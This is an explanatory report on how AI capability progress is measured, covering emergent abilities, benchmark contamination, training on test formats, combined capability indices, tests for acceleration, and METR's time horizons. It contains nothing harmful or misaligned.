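In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of compute. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold was the same for the three model sizes they trained longest.

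They then replaced accuracy on the two exams with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. Both still showed a turn at about the same loss. The Brier score also fell somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. With four options, a model that can't tell which is correct has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it gives 100% probability to a random option, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

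*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) also found that MMLU performance improved sharply when measured by Brier score. Models normally began to beat chance at about 10^22 FLOP, but after extra training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A simple logarithmic fit to compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Much of the sudden improvement on MMLU may therefore have come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

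The examples that researchers often put in the prompt may also explain apparent jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the supposed emergent abilities come from memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends removing these examples, using a continuous score, separating tasks by difficulty, and varying the prompt before claiming emergence.

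More recent work has strengthened the case for some real jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct next word, both during training and between model sizes. Altering a few attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that draw on earlier words) could bring out an ability before it appeared on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They regard it as an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

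### How a smooth loss can hide an abrupt skill

Training loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, and most skills affect only a tiny part of that text. Suppose a skill matters for one word in a thousand, and learning it cuts the loss on those words from 4 to 1. The model's probability of getting such a word right rises from about 2% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.003. If a model learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss can still look like a smooth curve. Barez and colleagues describe a theory along these lines, in which a model learns the skills that its training data requires most often before the rarer ones.

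Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, are the best-studied example. After seeing A B C A B, a model with induction heads can look back to the first A B and predict C. In the models researchers examined, these heads formed during a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) into training. The total loss curve showed only a small bump. The change was clear in a narrower measure, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which isolates how much the model benefits from the additional context.

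A sudden change in behavior can also have gradual causes. In experiments on small networks that learn modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), accuracy on new problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. The mechanism that solves the problems grows inside the network throughout the flat period.

Smoothness in one measure is therefore poor evidence of smoothness in another.

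### Training on the test's kind of task

Benchmark scores can also jump because developers start preparing their models for that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began reporting that they added questions, answers and instructions to their main training data. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

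The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' leads on both benchmarks shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave this kind of training only to older models, those models gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original leads.

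Equal training does not prove that the newer models were no better to begin with, because the 600,000 problems may have taught the older models new mathematics. A separate test supports the MMLU result without this problem, because it involved no additional training. The researchers scored MMLU without listing the options, by checking which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead fell to less than a point. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had almost no lead until the researchers converted the questions to multiple choice, which raised it to 11 to 12 points.

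Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this kind of preparation cheating, and a model that handles exam questions better may be more useful. But that improvement should not count as a general gain in efficiency. After the adjustment, the best score at each level of compute had risen since November 2023 by only about a sixth as much as it first appeared.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close equivalents, are in the training data. Developers try to remove exact copies, usually by searching for long strings of matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for questions with different wording but the same solution as a test question. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming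 tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming benchmark. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. They also found exact copies of about half of a logic benchmark, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected.

To measure the effect, they trained models on reworded questions from one half of a reasoning benchmark and tested them on the other half. When about four in every 10,000 training items were reworded questions, the rate they estimated for real training data, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. If the benchmark had an *α* of 4, a rise from 40% to 50% would look like two months of progress at the frontier, and a rise from 85% to 95% would look like six or seven months.

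Spiesberger and colleagues used a related benchmark as a check, since a real improvement in reasoning should raise scores there too. In their larger experiments, scores on the same reasoning benchmark rose by about 20 points, but scores on the related benchmark did not change. This check was weak, however, because the model started close to chance on the related benchmark.

Developers with access to the training data can search it for exact copies of test questions, near-duplicates and questions with similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing all 1,535 of a project's training tasks with 3,251 test questions in these three ways. Outsiders usually can't do this and have to write new questions after the model's training ends. Long answers offer some protection against contamination, because *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination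 on Generative Evaluations* found that they are exponentially harder to memorize than short ones. It also found that more training on fresh data weakens the effect of contamination.

### Prompts, tools and inference compute

The format of a test can affect how early in training an ability becomes visible. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compared two ways of testing analogies at different stages of one model's training. The model did better earlier in training when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to produce one. If a laboratory switches from asking for an answer to offering a choice of answers between two releases, part of the new model's lead will come from the easier test.

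The effect of a change in prompting depends on the model, so subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for it. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out intermediate steps improved results on mathematics problems only for models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. The only reliable check is to rerun the old and new models with the same prompts, preferably several.

A jump in scores can also come from a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code, search the web or try again after an error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* draws partly on published scores, and different models on the same benchmark often had different scaffolds. A better scaffold is real progress for users, but a researcher who wants to credit the gain to the model should test the old and new models with each scaffold.

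Inference compute is harder to equalize because newer models are often designed to use more of it. On the paper's capability scale, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and the reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 2.28, a gap equal to 11 months of progress at the usual rate. Some of the gap came from o1's training and some from its much longer answers, but the two scores alone don't show how much came from each. Researchers can compare the models at several equal budgets, measured in dollars or in words generated, much as Brundage compared versions of AlphaGo on different hardware. The older model also needs a way to use the larger budget, such as answering many times and submitting its most common answer.

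### The gap between release dates

Finally, a jump can come from comparing a model with the wrong predecessor. GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65 on the same scale, while GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier, scored 2.09. That gap equals a year of ordinary progress, so GPT-5 seems to be seven months ahead of the trend. But GPT-4.5 was not the best model available, because OpenAI's o3, released less than four months before GPT-5, had already scored 2.51. GPT-5's gain over o3 equals three months of progress, made in just under four months, which is close to the trend. Measured from GPT-4, which scored 1.60 in March 2023, GPT-5 was about half a year behind the trend.

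Checking for this takes only a list of release dates and scores. The comparison should start from the best earlier model by any developer.

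## Combining benchmarks into one scale and testing for a change of trend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the scores for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 in that comparison from 1,324 results that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. The average model took only about a fifth of the benchmarks, so the method has to compare models that may have no benchmark in common.

### Linking models through shared benchmarks

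Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. Neither has a score on the other's benchmark, but a third model scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope *α* of 4, the S-curve formula puts the third model ln(0.9/0.1)/4 ≈ 0.55 units above the old model and 0.55 units below the new one. The new model is therefore 1.1 units more capable than the old one, or two years of progress at the usual rate.

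The researchers do not know the slopes in advance. They start with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjust them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the tests together.

Many different scales fit the same scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of short language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using a different benchmark changed the results very little.

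The method doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in it forces capability to rise steadily, but the estimates still lie close to a straight line. The trend is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading companies publish their scores than on benchmarks those companies ignore. That difference is less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. If companies are preparing their models for particular tests, the effect on the combined scale seems to be modest.

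The scale still has weaknesses. The researchers think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and scores clustered near zero are weak evidence of exactly how hard a test is. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence for no good reason. The method also describes each model with a single number, which hides the difference between a model that is good at programming and one that is good with images.

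Epoch AI, which developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same approach but a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. GPT-5 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is roughly 24 ECI points, and the trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

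A combined scale can contradict people's impressions of a jump. A version of the analysis that includes older data puts GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4, and GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3, although many users found GPT-5 the smaller advance. One likely explanation is that OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen most of the improvement by the time GPT-5 arrived. The estimate for GPT-3 is also less reliable, because it is based on few scores.

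### Translating index points into compute

To turn a gain on this scale into a saving in training compute, one needs to know how much capability additional compute buys. The paper assumes that

*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute in FLOP and *b* represents the quality of the methods. The constant *k* is the same for every model. If a new method raises *b* by Δ*b*, the old method could reach the same capability only by raising ln(*F*) by Δ*b*/*k*. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

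*G* = exp(Δ*b* / *k*).

Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but not in method. The researchers used three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of models, with four models of different sizes in each generation. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times more compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. Using this value, they found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. This means efficiency grew by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

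The weak point is *k*, which was 0.20 for LLaMA 2 but 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The table shows how much this difference matters for a new model that beats the previous best with the same training compute.

| Value of *k* | Gain for a 0.3-unit jump | Gain for a 1-unit jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 12× | 4,200× |
| 0.168 (average) | 6× | 380× |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 4.5× | 150× |

Because *k* is in the exponent, the uncertainty grows quickly with the size of the jump. The highest estimate is less than three times the lowest for a 0.3-unit jump, but 28 times the lowest for a 1-unit jump. If the new model also used three times as much training compute, every figure in the table must be divided by three.

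The yearly rate is just as uncertain. Estimates from each LLaMA generation separately range from 1× to 50× a year, allowing for statistical error. The researchers were suspicious of the high figures from LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated *k* from all the models with known compute, whatever their methods, and got 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7× a year. That rate is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimating *k* across all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

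The size of a jump in years is much less sensitive to *k*. Dividing ln(*G*) by the logarithm of the yearly trend factor gives

(jump / *k*) / (yearly Δ*b* / *k*) = jump / yearly Δ*b*,

so *k* cancels out. It still has an indirect effect, because the estimate of Δ*b* depends on how much of the past improvement one attributes to compute. With the LLaMA 2 figures, Δ*b* is 0.26 a year and a 0.3-unit jump equals 14 months of progress in methods. With the LLaMA 3.1 figures, Δ*b* is 0.40 and the same jump equals nine months. Somebody who observes a jump on the index can therefore say with some confidence that it was worth about a year of progress in methods, while the corresponding compute saving could be 4.5× or 12×.

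### A test for acceleration

A long series of capability scores can also be used to look for an acceleration. The paper's test takes the scores of models that were the best at their release and fits two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, choosing both the breakpoint and the slopes. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one and reports an acceleration if this slope ratio reaches a threshold such as 2.

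Nobody knows the true date of any past acceleration, so the researchers tested the procedure on simulated data. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, each with scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The models' true capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. The procedure received only the benchmark scores, with random noise added. At a moderate noise level, it detected the acceleration within two to three months if it affected all the models.

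Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising the noise eightfold, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, an eightfold acceleration was not much easier to detect than a twofold one.

The test also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real doubling and the test catches every one. Out of 100 periods, it would flag those 10 and about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

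A short record after the breakpoint makes such errors likely. Over three months, a trend of 0.55 units a year adds only 0.14 units. If the first model in that period scores 0.05 too low and the last one 0.05 too high, the apparent gain is 0.24 units and the slope ratio is 1.7. The procedure also searches for the breakpoint that fits best, which makes it more likely to pick up a chance pattern like this.

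The test may also mistake a discontinuity for an acceleration, because two joined lines can bend but cannot jump. The earlier series 10, 20, 30, 70, 80, 90 has a single step in the fourth year. Its average rate since the third year is four times the old rate in the fourth year, 2.5 times in the fifth and twice in the sixth. The accelerating series 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 also has a ratio of 2 in the sixth year. Telling the two apart requires looking at the shape of the curve or waiting for more data, since the ratio keeps falling after a step but stays at 2 after the acceleration.

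### The break in 2024

On the real data, the test put a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 after it, a slope ratio of 1.95. This is just below the test's threshold of 2, so the change did not count as an acceleration. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to the middle of 2024.

The change was large enough to matter to forecasters, because a straight line through the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, since every model that raised the frontier after the start of October 2024 was one, but the dates do not quite match. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Progress may have begun to speed up for some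 other reason. Alternatively, a sudden jump in September may have shifted the estimated break back to the spring, because a continuous fitted line has to steepen before a jump to pass near the points on both sides of it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This guards against lucky fits better than the two-piece test does, because a curve that follows the noise in the early data will usually predict the later data badly.

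On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On this evidence, reasoning brought both a discontinuity and an acceleration. Several other curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, at about the same time, so the split between the two groups does not show which change caused the improvement.

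The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

The size of a later jump, measured in months of progress, depends on whether it is compared with the rate before or after the 2024 break. A gain of 0.3 units equals ten months of progress at the earlier rate but five at the later one. By AI Impacts' method, a jump in 2026 should be compared with the later, faster rate, because that was the established trend by then. Even that rate may now be out of date for Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR estimate that capabilities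 at the company are advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to interpret. It pays software engineers to complete a set of tasks, records how long each task takes them, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Because METR counts only the time people need, a model with a one-hour horizon may not take an hour to do such a task itself.

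To estimate the horizon *h*, METR fits each model's chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. The constant *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.5, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 73% of 15-minute tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

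Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people usually describe the trend by its doubling time. The first results, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster doubling, about every four months, from 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times, with the implied annual growth in parentheses.

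| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6×) | 196 days (3.6×) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6×) | 131 days (6.9×) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10×) | 89 days (17×) |

Changing the tasks made recent progress look considerably faster, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and the estimate for GPT-5 rose. The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

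In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This is about half the original estimate of seven months, but almost the same as the original tasks had already shown for the period since 2024. The November figure therefore confirms that the faster pace has lasted, but provides no clear evidence of a second acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, had predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute, but no such slowdown was visible by November.

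The time horizons and the combined benchmark scale agree fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), and that this formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula converts the capability trend before April 2024 to a horizon doubling time of 6.4 months, and the trend afterwards to 3.3 months. METR's figures were about seven months before the change in 2024 and four months after it. The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers fitted the formula to METR's data.

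### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

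This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024, since the best models crossed that range at about that time. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. But growth did not slow once models had left the flat region. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 3.7 months. The break in the combined benchmark scale also needs another explanation, because that scale does not use human times. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

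The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the successful attempts on each task, typically from about four tries, and ignores the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic chart and leaves its slope unchanged. The main remaining risk is an error that grows with task length. If METR tended to recruit better engineers for the harder tasks, for example, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are and the doubling time would be wrong.

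### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails many of the tasks. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress, so a discontinuity of half a year would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about a single model. Taken at face value, the rise from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes equals about four months of progress at that rate but took two and a half months, which put Opus 4.6 less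 than two months ahead of the trend.

Readers could also easily read too much into such a result. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, close to her original forecast. They used a new and harder set of tasks, though, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

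New tasks solve the problem only for a while, and they create others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A task that takes a person a week is expensive to time even once, and an open-ended task has no answer that a computer can check. Changing the tasks can also shift the trend, as the January revision did. If the slope changes just after a switch to new tasks, researchers should first run the older models on those tasks.

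### S-curves instead of an exponential

Any exponential trend in technology may turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was on June 6, 2025.

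The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison heavily favors the S-curve because the two methods minimize different errors. Ge and colleagues minimized the error in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the few recent models with long horizons. METR minimized the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which counts a factor-of-two error equally for old and new models. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and nobody had tested either curve on later models.

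Their second model has a more interesting explanation for the trend. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two components:

horizon = *γ*₁ · base · (1 + *γ*₂ · reasoning).

Each component follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. Base-model ability improved quickly at first and then began to level off, with an inflection point in November 2024. By then some models could reason, which kept the total growing. A series of such S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens, can look like one exponential for years, but growth ends when no new component replaces the last one.

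Ge and colleagues estimated that reasoning would reach its own inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then leveled off.

The single S-curve was the first to fail. An S-curve of this kind cannot rise above twice its height at the inflection point. The inflection point was in the middle of 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of between three and four hours. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that.

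The forecast from the two-component model has been little more accurate. Extending METR's seven-month trend from the last model in the data gives a horizon of about six hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts separate, and about ten hours in November. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, well above both figures. The change of tasks makes the exact gap uncertain, and four or five months is a short time in which to see a plateau, but progress so far has been faster than even the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues thought might be too optimistic.

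These results count against the predicted date of the plateau more than against the idea behind it. Ge and colleagues offered their model as an alternative to METR's and said that a new breakthrough could keep growth going. A supporter could therefore argue that another component has started to improve since February 2026. If components can be added this way, the model can fit almost any record after the fact. It would be testable only if researchers named the components in advance and measured each one separately, for instance by testing every new AI system with its reasoning switched on and off.

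## Telling a broad advance from an improvement at one task

Ge and colleagues' model treats reasoning as a component that lifts a system's whole time horizon. Many improvements instead save a lot of training compute on one kind of task and almost none on others. If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 100× on one benchmark and 1× (no gain) on nine others, somebody who tests only the first will report a gain of 100×. The ordinary average of the ten gains is 10.9×, while the geometric mean, the usual average for factors that multiply, is about 1.6×. If methods normally improve 3× a year, these three gains correspond to 4.2 years, 2.2 years and five months of progress.

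The five-month figure is the best summary of the method's effect on AI in general only if the ten benchmarks are a fair sample of what people want AI to do.

### Post-training gains on well-suited benchmarks

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including teaching a model to use a web browser, showing it worked examples, and having it write many answers and choose the best. For each technique, the researchers searched published results for a small model that used it and beat a larger model that didn't. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken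 about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20×.

Most of the techniques measured had a gain above 5× on at least one benchmark, but the gains varied greatly between benchmarks. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Technique | Where it helped most | Where it helped least |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | More than 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | No significant gain in translation |
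| Looking up similar text | 43× at predicting Wikipedia articles | Almost none on two other sets of text |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26× on a set of language tests | About 2× on two question-answering tests |
| Further training on cleaned scientific papers | More than 67× on hard mathematics | About 5× on easier mathematics and science |
| Training on instructions and human ratings (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900× at following instructions | None on many language tests |

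Toolformer got no better at translation even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT's 3,900× gain is the product of a 30× gain from human demonstrations and a 130× gain from human ratings. Davidson and colleagues call this figure overly optimistic because it measures how much people liked the model's answers, which the training on human ratings had optimized.

They also warn that inventors may have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques do especially well, and that a large gain may only mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on that benchmark. If ten times more compute raises a score by 20 points, a technique that adds 6 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(6/20), or about 2. If ten times more compute raises the score by only 2 points, the same 6 points are equivalent to multiplying compute by 1,000. When the researchers extrapolated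 for the model trained on scientific papers, they got 1,700× on one mathematics benchmark, and 1.2 million× when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

The survey is good evidence that cheap additions can greatly improve a model at particular tasks. But each gain applies only to the benchmark it came from.

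### The gain from reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) is the source of the common estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. It compares o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The researchers fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their training compute. They then found the training compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this gave about 9×. Two mathematics benchmarks gave figures of the same order of magnitude. Estimates from a similar comparison of two Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

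For the Claude models, the gain came about equally from reasoning training and longer answers. If the total gain was 10×, each contributed a factor of about 3.2. Even without extended reasoning, the newer model wrote two to three times as many words as its predecessor. Extended reasoning increased the word count by a further factor of 10 to 20.

To see how widely reasoning helped, Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which it had both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning made little difference on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing test. OpenAI also reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing.

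One explanation is that developers can most easily train a model on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Another is that tasks such as GeoBench depend on how well a model interprets images. Neither explanation fits every case, since reasoning models did notably better on another visual test and led on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

This evidence suggests that reasoning was a much broader improvement than most of the techniques in the 2023 survey. But the 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning fails to help, because most benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers. The figure also depends only on whether scores improved, not by how much, and a 5-point improvement may be large or small depending on where it falls on the benchmark's S-curve.

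### Loss on general text

Testing a method on text about a wide range of subjects avoids having to choose benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments of this kind on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. The researchers measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, when they left out a given improvement. A method that helps only with school mathematics would barely change that loss.

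This test requires access to the probabilities a model gives to each word, and varied text that the model has not seen in training. Looking up similar passages produced a gain of 43× on Wikipedia articles but almost none on two other collections, so a researcher who tested only on Wikipedia would have mistaken a specialized improvement for a general one.

Text loss also misses much of what developers now do after the main training. It measures how well a model predicts the next word without intermediate steps, so the first reasoning models could have shown no gain on it even though they were worth 10× on mathematics.

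### A separate trend for each domain

Researchers can instead track several domains separately and count how many of them a new model has pushed well above their own trends. Epoch AI publishes versions of its capability index for individual domains. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores for two models:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
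|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Someone who chose between the two models by overall score would have picked the weaker one for programming.

These scores compare two models at one time. To test whether an advance was broad, a researcher also needs a record in each domain long enough to establish a trend. Even then, measurement error can produce false jumps. Suppose it makes a model appear six months ahead of trend in any given domain 10% of the time, independently of the other domains. With ten domains, the chance of at least one false jump is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, while the chance of five or more is below 0.2%. A jump in one domain is therefore weak evidence of a real advance, but jumps in five would be hard to explain by chance. Real domains are less independent than this because they overlap.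 For example, a single improvement in writing code could count in both programming and cybersecurity.

### Residuals and principal components

A capability index contains some information about breadth. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's estimated capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is called the residual. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that such predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted. On GeoBench, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

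The S-curve formula converts a residual into time. If the index predicts 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 and the model scores 70%, the model is ln(0.7/0.3)/4 ≈ 0.21 units better at that benchmark than at the average one. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little under five months of progress.

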